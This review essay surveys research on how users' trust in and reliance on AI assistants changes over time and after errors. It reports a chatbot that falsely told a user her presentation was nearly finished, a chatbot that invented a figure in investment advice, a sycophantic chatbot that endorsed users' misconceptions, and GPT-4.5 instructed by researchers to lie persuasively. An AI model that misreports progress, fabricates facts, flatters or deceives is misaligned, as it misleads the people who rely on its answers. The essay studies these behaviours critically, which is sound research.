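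The samples were also tiny. If the true correlation between faith and trust were 0.5, the correlation measured in a study of six people would typically fall anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9. Three predictors that each had a true correlation of 0.5 with trust could easily look like one strong predictor and two useless ones, and a different one could look strongest at the next measurement. The studies with nine and ten people are only slightly more precise. A change in the best predictor might mean that the basis of trust changed, but it could easily be chance.

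Even a large study with the same questions would reveal little about the kind of faith people have in a partner. Muir's model describes faith in motives, but the question about the pump covers only performance in new conditions. Her model also included responsibility, which the sociologist Bernard Barber described as a duty to put other people's interests before one's own. The questionnaire measured this as whether the pump performed the task it was designed for. An operator could give the pump top marks on both questions without believing that it cared about anyone.

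An AI assistant can say that it wants to help, apologise for a mistake and remember a user's birthday. Lee and See expected people to attribute intentions to automation more readily as it took on human characteristics such as speech. Early faith in an assistant could therefore include a belief that it intends to help the user, as well as a belief that it can handle new questions. An operator who rates the pump 90 for faith is expressing only a belief that it can handle new situations.

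Users of AI assistants may also get slower feedback. Operators of the pasteurising plant could see their score and where the milk went, so they could build up a record of the pump's performance within a few sessions. A user who asks an assistant about a point of tax law may not find out for a year whether the answer was right, if she ever does. Even if trust in the pump did eventually depend on its predictability, trust in an assistant might take much longer to reach that stage or might never reach it.

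### What order should researchers assume?

These studies don't justify assuming any fixed order. The reversed sequence was found in only six people and didn't replicate, while the result that dependability comes first depends on a question that closely resembles the measure of trust. It is safer to assume that trust can start from whatever information a person already has, such as a company's reputation, a friend's recommendation or an hour of testing.

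How long someone has used an assistant doesn't show why she trusts it. A new user may already believe that the assistant acts in her interest, while someone who has used it for three years may trust it only with the two tasks she has checked. To find out whether the basis of trust changes, researchers have to survey the same people at first use and again later, asking separately about the assistant's abilities and its intentions.

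## How do trust and use of AI assistants change over weeks and months?

The students who ran Lee's simulated dairy worked with the same pump for a few sessions. People use AI assistants for months or years, on tasks they choose themselves, while companies keep changing the assistants. Several research groups have followed users for one week to ten months. Some found that trust fell, some that it rose, and some that users' levels of trust diverged, so trust doesn't seem to change in any one direction with time alone.

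### Do people trust assistants more as time passes?

*A longitudinal study on artificial intelligence adoption* (Polyportis, 2024) surveyed students in the Netherlands about ChatGPT twice, eight months apart. Of the 355 who qualified for the first survey, 222 were still students at the second and answered it completely. They rated their trust by how much they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that ChatGPT was reliable, secure and trustworthy. They also rated how much they used it for their studies, how able and free they felt to use it (perceived control), and how uneasy it made them (creepiness).

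| | First survey | Eight months later | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 3.67 | 3.05 | −0.25 |
| Trust | 3.84 | 3.08 | about −0.1 |
| Perceived control | 4.93 | 3.50 | about 0.3 |
| Creepiness | 2.81 | 2.34 | about 0.4 |

Trust and use both fell, and students whose trust fell more tended to cut their use more. The change in trust was the best predictor of the change in use, although all the predictors together explained only about a quarter of the variation. Perceived control fell the most, which Polyportis suspects was because of new university rules. If so, some students may have used ChatGPT less because they thought they weren't allowed to use it.

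The correlations are peculiar. (Polyportis reports the first, and the other three follow from the published averages, spreads and test statistics.) The heavy users at the start were, if anything, lighter users than average eight months later, whereas heavy users of a product usually go on using it more than other people do. The pattern for trust is similar but weaker. Perhaps students' habits and opinions changed almost completely, or perhaps something went wrong with the data. The drop in the averages doesn't depend on these correlations, so it is the safer result. It shows that students' trust in an assistant doesn't always resist what they see or hear about it, though we can't tell from the study whether they had noticed errors or just followed the public debate.

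By contrast, programmers' trust rose on at least one question. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students answered questions about their trust in GitHub Copilot, a code-writing assistant, before using it, soon afterwards and after extended use. Their average answers started below neutral. After extended use, they agreed more that Copilot's output was as good as a highly competent person's. At each step, trust rose for some students, fell for others and stayed the same for the rest. Programmers can often run code and see whether it works, so they may have had better evidence than students who asked ChatGPT about their coursework.

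Trust can also rise in one respect while falling in another. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a small pilot study with three surveys over six months. Participants came to see AI as more reliable, but their ratings of data safety fell from 5.5 in the second survey to 4.9 in the third. A questionnaire that averaged the two could easily have shown no change.

### The six-wave American panel

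Researchers at the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM) in Tübingen, Germany, ran the largest of these surveys. They questioned Americans about generative AI six times, every two months from September 2024 to July 2025. The sample consisted mainly of people who already used AI and wasn't representative of the population (Henestrosa, 2025, *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set*).

The first wave had 1,007 participants and the last had 434, a drop of 57%. Dropout on this scale can change the average trust rating even if no one's trust changes. For example, if half of a panel always rates its trust at 6 and the other half always at 4, the average starts at 5.0 but rises to 5.3 once half of the low-trust people leave. Comparing each person only with their own earlier answers avoids this problem, but it can't show whether trust changed among those who left.

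In each wave of the panel study described in Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation*, people rated how useful and how creepy they found their favourite AI based on a language model, how much they trusted it, and how willing they were to hand decisions and tasks to AI. Ehrhardt set out to test whether someone who finds the AI less useful than usual in one wave trusts it less in the next, and whether losses of trust affect delegation more than gains do. Both tests bear on how people respond to disconfirming evidence, but the abstract doesn't report the results. In January 2026, Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues still listed several of the project's analyses as in progress in *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*.

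Asking users about their favourite AI can also hide a loss of trust. Someone who abandons an assistant after a bad mistake and switches to a competitor may rate her new favourite as highly as she once rated the old one, so her trust would appear steady.

The group's published results don't suggest that people grow closer to AI. In *From Tools to Companions?*, people increasingly saw AI as a tool, although Luther and Sarigül had expected them to see it increasingly as a social actor. Their intention to use AI started high and declined, with a slight upturn, whether they saw it as a tool or a social actor. *Navigating the evolving landscape of human reliance on generative AI*, from the podcast network WRKdefined, gives a second-hand account of an article on what is probably the same panel. It says people became less willing to delegate tasks and disclose information to AI, especially for personal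 matters, while their willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable.

In *Handing over the Pen?*, Luther and Kimmerle analysed the first wave, in which people said how much AI help they would want with eight writing tasks. Those who found AI more trustworthy or more humanlike were more willing to delegate writing to it. Seeing AI as intelligent or as a social actor made no significant difference.

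But a pattern across people may not describe how any one person changes. In *Tool or social actor?*, Klein and Utz (2026) asked why people who see AI as a social actor might find it more credible. Within each wave, this seemed to be partly because they enjoyed it more and thought it more intelligent. Changes within individuals from wave to wave did not support this explanation. So although people who think an assistant is intelligent tend to believe it, there is no sign here that a user who comes to think her assistant more intelligent will believe it more two months later.

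In doctoral research described in IWM's *When and how do we decide to use AI?* (2026), Ehrhardt found that people often consider AI less trustworthy and riskier than human experts but still prefer it in certain situations. This supports one of the four explanations of unchanged trust, that people can keep using AI without trusting it.

### Users who move apart

Averages over hundreds of people can stay flat while individuals change in opposite directions. In *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026) looked more closely at a small group, asking 27 Swedes and Norwegians aged 18 to 30 to use My AI, a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, as they liked for four weeks in 2024. The participants came from the researchers' own networks and had little experience of My AI. They answered open questions after one week, halfway through and at the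 end, and 25 completed all three rounds.

Some participants found the chatbot more natural to talk to after a month and discovered new uses for it. Others grew more critical as they noticed inaccuracies, advertising or vagueness about what happened to their data, and several said they would stop using it. Most had found it helpful for everyday purposes, but many wouldn't rely on it for facts. One participant cooked an excellent carbonara from its instructions. Another used it only for inspiration because they thought nobody could verify what it said. These users limited their trust to tasks where a mistake would do them little harm, as Lee and See would recommend.

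Participants who treated My AI as a search tool were often disappointed, while those who treated it as a social chatbot were more tolerant of imprecision. This could be error discounting, in which a social relationship makes people lenient. But people who want company from a chatbot probably also ask it fewer questions with a right answer, so they can reasonably give inaccuracies little weight. The survey can't separate the two explanations because the two groups weren't judging the same error.

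A much larger study followed 875 store managers as they repeatedly decided how much to delegate to an AI system, and found a similar split. Some recognised what the AI could do, were very willing to delegate, and worked with it more and more. Others tended to reduce its role.

A record of decisions doesn't directly show willingness to delegate, so the researchers inferred it with a hidden Markov model. The model assumes that each manager is in one of a few states at any time, such as high or low willingness. The state sets the odds that the manager delegates, and the manager may move to another state before the next decision. Suppose that managers delegate 80% of the time in the high state and 20% in the low state. If a manager stays in one state for five decisions and delegates in four of them, that particular sequence is 64 times as likely in the high state (0.8⁴ × 0.2) as in the low one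 (0.2⁴ × 0.8). The researchers fit the model by finding the odds of delegating and the chances of moving between states that best match all the managers' decisions together. If the chances of moving are small, managers who start in different states remain in different states for a long time.

The researchers describe a feedback loop in which managers' appraisals of the AI's performance shaped their willingness to delegate to it, which in turn affected their appraisals. The loop could preserve distrust as well as trust, because a manager who stops delegating sees fewer of the AI's results and may never find out that it has improved. Managers who were highly willing to delegate also tended to perform better, but this doesn't prove that the others were wrong to hold back. The AI may have suited some stores more than others, or good managers may have been quicker to find uses for it.

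### Why rising use isn't rising trust

Delegation is a form of reliance, and a manager can delegate more for reasons unrelated to trust, such as having less time, working on tasks where mistakes matter less, or having a boss who expects it. Most field data have this limitation because a company can easily record what people do with an assistant but has to ask them separately what they think of it.

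Coding agents, for example, edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, typically asking permission first unless the programmer lets them proceed. Suppose a company finds that new users approve 20% of actions without looking and that users with a year's experience approve 50% that way. The experienced users rely on the agent more at the moment of approval, and they might trust it more. But they might also have learned to confine it to a copy of the project where it can't do damage, or to read the finished code instead of each step, or they might be tired of approval requests. The agent may also have improved over the year, in which case the higher approval rate could reflect better-calibrated trust, and programmers who found it useless may have stopped using it before the year was up.

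A log would be more informative if it recorded what happens after a failure. If the agent deletes something important and the programmer goes back to checking every action for a week, her earlier approvals probably depended on her expecting it to act well. If she keeps approving actions as before, we need to know whether she had a backup, because she may have been relying on that instead.

### What happens to trust after an error?

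Surveys over months rarely show which errors people encountered. Two sets of shorter experiments controlled the errors. *Trust Development and Explainability* (Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues, 2024) reports a seven-day study of 171 people in Vienna. Participants learned new texts and took quizzes with help from a simulated system that gave personalised recommendations. Some received correct recommendations and others faulty ones, and some people in each group could also see explanations.

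People had known the system for only a few days, but they still perceived a faulty recommendation as a violation of trust and didn't explain it away completely. This makes it more plausible that some of the steady trust outside laboratories persists because users never discover the errors. There was also a trend for people to find the system more trustworthy when explanations were available, even if they didn't open them. Users can't judge whether a recommendation is correct from an explanation they haven't read, but they might take its availability as a sign that the makers have nothing to hide.

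*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral thesis at Eindhoven University of Technology, covers longer experience with AI. One experiment placed the AI's errors either early or late in a series of legal decisions. In another, people planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks with an AI whose performance changed. The thesis also includes interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years.

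Trust and reliance were related but changed differently over time. Some first experiences worked as an anchor, so people adjusted too slowly when the AI's performance changed and relied on it too much or too little for a while. For example, a person may keep accepting answers from an assistant that started well but got worse, or keep rejecting answers from one that started badly but improved.

People also became more tolerant of errors as they got used to the AI. The thesis interprets this as a sign that trust can recover, though it says recovery may not always be appropriate. Similarly, in trials of self-driving pods, passengers recovered faster from an alarming trip if they had already had four good ones. But people who are more familiar with an AI have usually seen more of its record, so their greater tolerance could be a reasonable weighing of the evidence or a way of excusing errors.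 Only comparing their tolerance with the AI's actual accuracy at the time could show which.

### Heavy users who carried on after serious failures

Researchers at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, think that trust is the wrong concept for explaining why people keep using chatbots. This is the interview study that rejects Muir's sequence. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. They recruited people who used at least one chatbot every day, and for 40 of the 51 the main one was ChatGPT. (The 51 include at least one friend who joined a participant's interview, and who didn't have to be a daily user.)

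Each main participant first recorded short videos about three notable experiences with AI. Researchers then interviewed them at home or at work for about two hours, often going through their recent conversations with the chatbot. In four cases per country, a friend or relative joined for another hour, so the researchers could compare participants' accounts of themselves with what others had seen. The researchers also held follow-up interviews remotely.

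Most participants felt that AI had increased their agency, which Beacock and colleagues define as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them. The researchers sorted the gains into five kinds: completing tasks faster, thinking more clearly, handling emotions better, getting on better with others and, less often, dealing with complicated institutions. For example, a father in Singapore used a chatbot to learn enough about autism to judge whether his son's clinicians were competent.

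Participants said their appreciation and use of AI assistants rose sharply at first, and later failures did little to reverse this. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She was furious, but said "it wasn't like I'm not going to use it anymore." The same kind of chatbot had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult, and that help mattered more to her than the failed presentation.

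Sal, an American medical student, asked a chatbot for investment advice and noticed only after a long exchange that it had invented a figure. The mistake didn't make him more cautious. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he told the researchers. Dagmar, a German lawyer, used chatbots for translation in her practice but warned that their wrong results were hard to tell from right ones.

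Beacock and colleagues conclude that these people were weighing what they gained from AI against the possible consequences of an error, and judging how it made them feel about their own abilities, rather than deciding whether to trust a machine. On this view, perceived agency, rather than trust, explains how users behave, and their behavior no longer fits the idea that they grant trust for good performance and withdraw it after failures.

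The gains varied with people's circumstances. Participants with chaotic lives and little support used chatbots for more sensitive matters and reported the largest improvements. Angela, who had lost a parent and drifted away from her friends, called hers a "big sister" and credited it with reversing her prediabetes. People with stable lives mostly used AI as a tool for limited tasks. Those who doubted themselves were more likely to defer to the chatbot and to blame themselves when it failed, as Lila did after spending far too long revising the same email with ChatGPT. This self-blame is particularly harmful because each error the user excuses lowers her confidence in her own judgement and makes her more dependent on the assistant.

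### Have gains in agency replaced trust?

The interviews are good evidence that people can keep using an assistant after serious failures, even when they don't consider it reliable. They don't show that agency has replaced trust, mainly because continued use isn't a measure of trust.

A user can benefit from an assistant she doesn't trust. If it saves her 30 minutes on each of 19 tasks and wastes three hours on the twentieth, she has still gained six and a half hours. It would be foolish to stop using it because of one failure, but also to leave it alone with something important the night before a meeting. Teddy, a salesman in the study, reasoned similarly that the risk is worth taking if errors are rare and a mistake would do little harm. This is close to calculus-based trust, and perceived agency might simply be a large gain in that calculation.

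The sample may make the failures look less harmful than they are. Suppose 100 people start using a chatbot, all of them experience a serious failure, and 60 give up. A researcher who later recruits daily users will meet only the other 40, all of whom will say the failure didn't stop them. Beacock and colleagues deliberately recruited intensive users to study the effects of long use, and they acknowledge that the sample isn't representative. It can help explain why people stay, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many leave. Polyportis, who didn't select for daily use, found that trust and use fell together.

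The reports of early surges come from participants' memories. The researchers questioned people who were already daily users, so there is no record of how much anyone used or valued a chatbot in the first weeks. People who are pleased with a product may remember starting to use it as more dramatic than it was.

What participants said about trust may also differ from what they did. Sal said he had never trusted the chatbot, yet he relied on a key figure it had invented through a long conversation about investments before he noticed the error. To find out whether a failure changed his reliance, researchers would have to look at how he handled later figures. The study reports that participants didn't cut back on how often or how widely they used AI, but they may have changed how much they checked.

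Some participants' words sound like the kinds of trust that agency is supposed to have replaced. Sheilagh, a young musician, said of her chatbot, "It feels like the AI is invested in my growth." This nearly matches the definition of identification-based trust, and Angela's phrase "big sister" suggests an emotional bond. Beacock and colleagues consider emotional trust as an explanation but prefer to describe people and chatbots as increasingly shaping each other. Their interviews aren't enough to tell which explanation is better, since someone who feels more capable with a supportive chatbot's help may also have come to trust it, and the feeling and the trust could strengthen each other.

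Two other participants' experiences are evidence against agency as a general explanation of use. Isaac, who works in the semiconductor industry, often used AI to look things up without feeling any more capable, so people can use AI regularly without perceiving a gain in agency. When ChatGPT failed to solve one of Teddy's problems, he tried DeepSeek, a competing chatbot, and got an answer at once. ChatGPT remained his usual tool, so a count of his daily visits to it would not have shown that he stopped relying on it for that problem after it failed.

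Of the four explanations of unchanged trust, the Jigsaw study mostly supports the one in which use never depended on trust. Rhonda's account is also consistent with a reasonable weighing of one failure against many benefits. But the benefits she listed were mostly about her life as a whole, and the help she got with leaving a cult is little evidence that a chatbot can finish a presentation on time. She may have been right to keep using it, but if those benefits were why she kept trusting it with urgent work, she was excusing the error.

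### Has anyone seen trust move from one stage to another?

None of these studies showed that the basis of a person's trust changed over time. They recorded how much people trusted, used, delegated to or felt attached to an assistant.

The store managers' hidden states are the closest to stages of trust, because people move between them. But the states are levels of willingness to delegate, whatever the reason for it. A manager could enter the same high state because she had checked the AI's record or because she felt that it was on her side. A hidden Markov model also sorts people into separate states by design, even if their willingness changes smoothly, so the states are not evidence that trust develops in steps.

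Emotional attachment can grow within weeks. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to talk to an assigned chatbot about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks. Another 60 used the internet and AI as usual. The researchers compared the changes in the two groups to cancel out anything that affected everybody, such as news about AI. Attachment rose by about 33 percentage points in the first group, and perceived empathy by about 26. About a quarter of the people who started the study dropped out.

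The researchers had deliberately recruited lonelier people, though, and one suggested activity was to try to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the chatbot. People who try this for five weeks may well report feeling attached. Among Snapchat users, who received no such suggestion, Landerberg and colleagues found nobody who described a strong social bond after four weeks. Chandra and colleagues' weekly measures also didn't test whether attached users judged the chatbot's answers more leniently, as they should if they were moving towards identification. A separate four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI comes closer to testing this.

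The American panel's question about whether people saw AI as a tool or as a social actor came closer to measuring the basis of trust. Identification seems to require a social actor, because a tool has no aims that a user could share. The shift Luther and Sarigül found toward seeing AI as a tool therefore goes against the staged account, at least for the average user. A minority may have moved the other way.

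Users also seem to judge an assistant's motives from the beginning, before they know its record. After one week with My AI, a Snapchat user complained that the adverts it sent her were "shoving in my face that it's all about earning money." She had hardly had time to learn how accurate the chatbot was. In the staged models, judgements about motives become central only at the end.

What people do after an AI assistant fails is still poorly documented. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), which asked people about hypothetical everyday tasks, calls for longitudinal studies of whether users keep the same limits on an AI's authority after it succeeds or fails. Data from the American panel could already be used to partly test the stages, because the same people answered questions about trust, usefulness and closeness over most of a year. If trust forms in these stages, perceived usefulness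 should predict it best in the first wave, and closeness should matter more by the sixth. The analysis would have to exclude anyone whose favourite assistant changed between those waves.

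## Do users change their reliance when an assistant is repeatedly wrong?

Users may keep trusting an assistant because they excuse its errors or because they never see any. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) controlled how often an assistant was wrong and whether participants learned the correct answers. Participants who learned the answers came to rely less on an assistant that was always wrong. Those who didn't learn them followed it about as often as they followed one that was always right.

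### Five conversations with an adviser

In the first experiment, 123 psychology undergraduates answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. An earlier group of students had answered only 47% of the questions correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

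Participants then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible, lying if that helped. It established a track record in the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer every time with one group, half the time with another, and never with a third. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer.

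Participants in the first experiment saw the correct answer after each conversation (ground-truth feedback). The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody saw the correct answers. Since the two experiments took place at different times, a third randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also dropped the adviser that was right half the time, and gave about half of the participants a one-line hint instead of a conversation.

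The table shows how many participants switched to the adviser's answer on the final question, depending on its record in the first four conversations.

| | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, conversation with feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3, conversation without feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
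| Experiment 3, hint with feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| Experiment 3, hint without feedback | 19% | – | 16% |

The final question in the first two experiments was one the participant was very unsure about, with average confidence just over 20%. Someone that unsure might change her answer without any persuasion. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of this as (1 − c)/2, where c is her confidence, which gives about 40% when c is 0.21. Yet 61% still followed the always-wrong adviser, which is more than chance would explain. Participants learned something from the adviser's four errors in a row, but less than they could have. On questions with two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can pick the other option.

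In the third experiment, each participant's final question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so everyone who switched was over-relying. The gap between 67% and 21% with feedback is far too large to be chance, but the gap between 38% and 48% without feedback could easily be chance.

Feedback also did some harm. Participants who knew that the adviser had been right four times gave up a correct answer in 67% of cases, compared with 38% for those who got no feedback on the same adviser. In the first experiment, the adviser that had always been right before persuaded 96% of participants when its fifth answer was wrong. Feedback showed people how reliable the adviser had been, but didn't help them recognise its next error.

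The adviser's record mattered for hints too, although hints gave no reasons and left no room for rapport. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants may simply have learned whether the source was a good guide to the answer. Conversation made advice more persuasive overall (42% switched, compared with 17% for hints), but on the main measure it didn't significantly change how much the record mattered.

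### Was reliance lost or earned?

Jones and colleagues conclude that people rely heavily on AI advisers at first and somewhat less if they see errors, rather than starting with low reliance that grows as the adviser proves reliable. In their fourth experiment, the AI persuaded 83% of the participants who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had any record. In the first experiment, the always-wrong adviser's success rate in such disagreements fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. Without feedback, reliance showed little sign of changing between conversations. This high initial reliance resembles the strong trust that strangers and new couples report before they have much to go on.

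This fits questions that people are unsure about quite well, since nearly everyone follows the adviser on them anyway and reliance has little room to rise. It fits the third experiment less well, because feedback on a perfect record raised switching by 29 percentage points, about as much as feedback on a terrible record lowered it (27 points). Participants had confidently got two of the early questions wrong, so those with the always-right adviser had twice seen it correct an answer they were sure of. A good record may therefore increase reliance mainly among users who would otherwise trust their own judgement.

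### What did participants notice?

Missed errors only partly explain the results without feedback. In the second experiment, participants rated how often the adviser had said something wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. The always-right adviser averaged 3.0 and the other two 4.0. Participants also resisted some of the false claims. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations, 83% switched to the always-right adviser's answer, but only 53% switched to the always-wrong adviser's. Yet on the final question, they followed both advisers equally often.

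Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. That can be reasonable, because someone who never learns who was right in a disagreement has little reason to trust the other person less. The ratings may also overstate what participants noticed at the time. Participants gave them at the end, when someone who remembered disagreeing with the adviser might have inferred that it was often wrong.

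The design also removed a clue that people usually have, which is how often an adviser contradicts things they are sure of. Participants had confidently answered two of the first four questions correctly and two incorrectly. The always-right adviser agreed with the two correct answers and disputed the other two, while the always-wrong adviser did the reverse, so each would have seemed right twice and wrong twice to a participant who was sure of all four. In everyday life, most of what people are sure of is true, so an assistant that keeps contradicting it is probably unreliable. The experiments may therefore underestimate how well people can spot a bad assistant without being told the answers.

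Trust and reliance differed more clearly when participants received feedback. In the first experiment, 61% followed the always-wrong adviser on the final question, but its average reliability rating in the survey afterwards was only 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the always-right one. Participants may have found its argument convincing without trusting the adviser. A proof can persuade people regardless of who wrote it, so whether they switch answers after a conversation depends on the quality of the argument as well as their reliance on the adviser. Whether they follow a hint is a better measure of reliance alone, and after four wrong hints with feedback, only 6% of participants followed the fifth.

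Still, trust is related to behaviour. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people who searched for information with a chatbot and found that those who trusted chatbots more gave fewer correct answers when the chatbot was wrong.

### Mistaken or deceptive?

The staged models predict that a betrayal damages established trust much more than an honest mistake does, which requires users to tell the two apart. Jones and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were errors, and how likely that someone had instructed it to mislead them. In the first experiment, the average ratings for the always-wrong adviser were 5.7 out of 7 for error and 5.9 for instructed deception. The adviser had been instructed to argue for every wrong answer, and the model could answer the questions correctly when not told to mislead.

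Participants who knew that the adviser was unreliable didn't know why. But the experiment didn't include an honest but badly informed adviser, so we can't tell whether people would have rated one differently. The consent form had also warned that the study involved some deception, which probably made participants more suspicious than ordinary users. A user whose shopping assistant secretly favours certain products would have no such warning, and could easily blame its bad recommendations on incompetence.

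### Would people be more careful if more was at stake?

The participants had no financial reason to be right, which may have made them easy to persuade. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested the effect of payment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, using experiments where the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. In one experiment with 843 people, some earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question.

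Payment reduced reliance but didn't eliminate it. People asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.3 when it wasn't. Their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%, but people without the AI got 27 or 28% right. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, combined payment with feedback on each question, and a faulty AI still lowered people's accuracy. Low motivation probably explains some, but not most, of the persuasion that Jones and colleagues found.

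The effects of the experiments' other limits are harder to assess. Most participants were psychology students, and the only group from outside the university always received feedback. All five conversations took place in one session, so they provide little evidence about someone who has used an assistant for two years. The adviser also differed from a commercial assistant, which doesn't normally try to talk users into false answers and is rarely wrong four times out of four. Persuasive lies should be harder to detect than honest mistakes, but an unbroken run of errors should make the adviser's unreliability easier to detect than occasional errors would.

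The models are also old. The first three experiments used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, and the fourth used GPT-5. GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded that the participant was right, mostly when defending a false answer, but GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations. If later models are as persistent as GPT-5 when instructed to mislead, the conversation itself will give users even less help in noticing false answers.

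### Why did earlier studies find that people abandon algorithms?

This seems to contradict a well-known finding from before chatbots. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when its mistakes are smaller than their own. In their first study, participants and a statistical model predicted how well business students had done, using the same details from the students' applications. Some participants saw the results of 15 predictions by the model, by themselves or by both, and others saw none. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

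The model predicted more accurately than people did in all five studies, and 83% of the participants who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. These participants were still less likely to choose the model than people who hadn't seen it perform. Average confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 among people who had seen no predictions and 2.5 among people who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own, larger errors had no significant effect on people's confidence in themselves.

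But Dietvorst and colleagues showed their participants the true result after every prediction. Jones and colleagues also found that people relied less on a bad adviser when they could see its errors. The two papers conflict only if we compare people who saw errors with people who didn't, and Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to use algorithms more readily when errors go unseen. Logg and colleagues, who found that people preferred advice from algorithms, also note that an influential set of papers on algorithm aversion studied people who had just seen an algorithm fail.

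Both papers also suggest that people expect too much from machines at first. One of Dietvorst and colleagues' tasks was to rank the 50 American states by number of airline passengers. People who had seen no predictions expected the model to get 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right, while people who had watched it make ten predictions expected 15. The model actually got 6 right. Seeing the errors made people's estimates more accurate, though still too optimistic, but it also led more of them to make the worse choice.

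Participants had to use the model for every prediction or not at all, which may have exaggerated their aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output. Chatbot users can always do this, for example by keeping one paragraph of an answer and deleting the next. Participants with GPT-4.5 could also decide on each question whether to rely on it, and they often had no good idea of their own to use instead.

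Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment allows a rough test of the claim that people judge machines more harshly than humans. It compared GPT-5 with other participants acting as advisers, and gave everyone feedback. Across all conversations, 83% of people agreed with the AI's answer afterwards and 65% with the human's. On the final question, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

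A poor record therefore reduced reliance on the AI much more than reliance on a human, as Dietvorst and colleagues would predict, but reliance on the AI started so much higher that it didn't end up lower. This isn't evidence that people prefer an AI to a knowledgeable person, because the human advisers had to defend answers researchers assigned them, often on subjects they knew little about. Even when defending a true answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations (one claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall), compared with 5% for GPT-5. People who had read such an explanation might not trust the adviser more after learning that the answer was right.

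People also reject good advice from algorithms. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with people at the West Point military academy. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, more often than they accepted incorrect advice. Someone who always sticks to their first answer would also reject a lot of correct advice, so these rejections don't necessarily show a dislike of algorithms.

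### When people can see the error

Other recent experiments varied how easy errors were to see. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one AI judgement about whether something was morally acceptable, along with the AI's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the researchers had altered the rest by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

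| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Trust fell most after the errors that people noticed most often. Among people shown flawed reasoning, those who reported an error rated their trust in the AI at 1.99 on average, while those who missed it rated it at 3.12, nearly as high as people shown sound reasoning. Since 69% of people noticed a contradiction, average trust after one would be 0.69 × 1.99 + 0.31 × 3.12 = 2.34 if only noticing mattered, which is almost exactly the actual figure. The same calculation gives 2.67 for a missing step, somewhat below the actual 2.86. People who already distrusted the AI may have looked harder for errors, which would exaggerate the effect of noticing. But the researchers decided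 which kind of error each person saw, so prior distrust can't easily explain why obvious errors reduced trust more than subtle ones.

Users rarely notice some of the faults that harm them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, 2025), novices solved problems with two chatbots, one that tended to endorse their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The agreeable chatbot led to worse results, yet 71% of participants didn't notice that it was sycophantic, and they rated the two as equally reliable.

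Users' own accounts also suggest that the visibility of errors matters. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that encountering invented answers hadn't changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant one. Some of the last group hadn't known that chatbots invent things, and probably lost trust when the survey showed them an example. One wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure." The assistant hadn't changed, so this person had kept trusting it only because they hadn't seen evidence of the problem.

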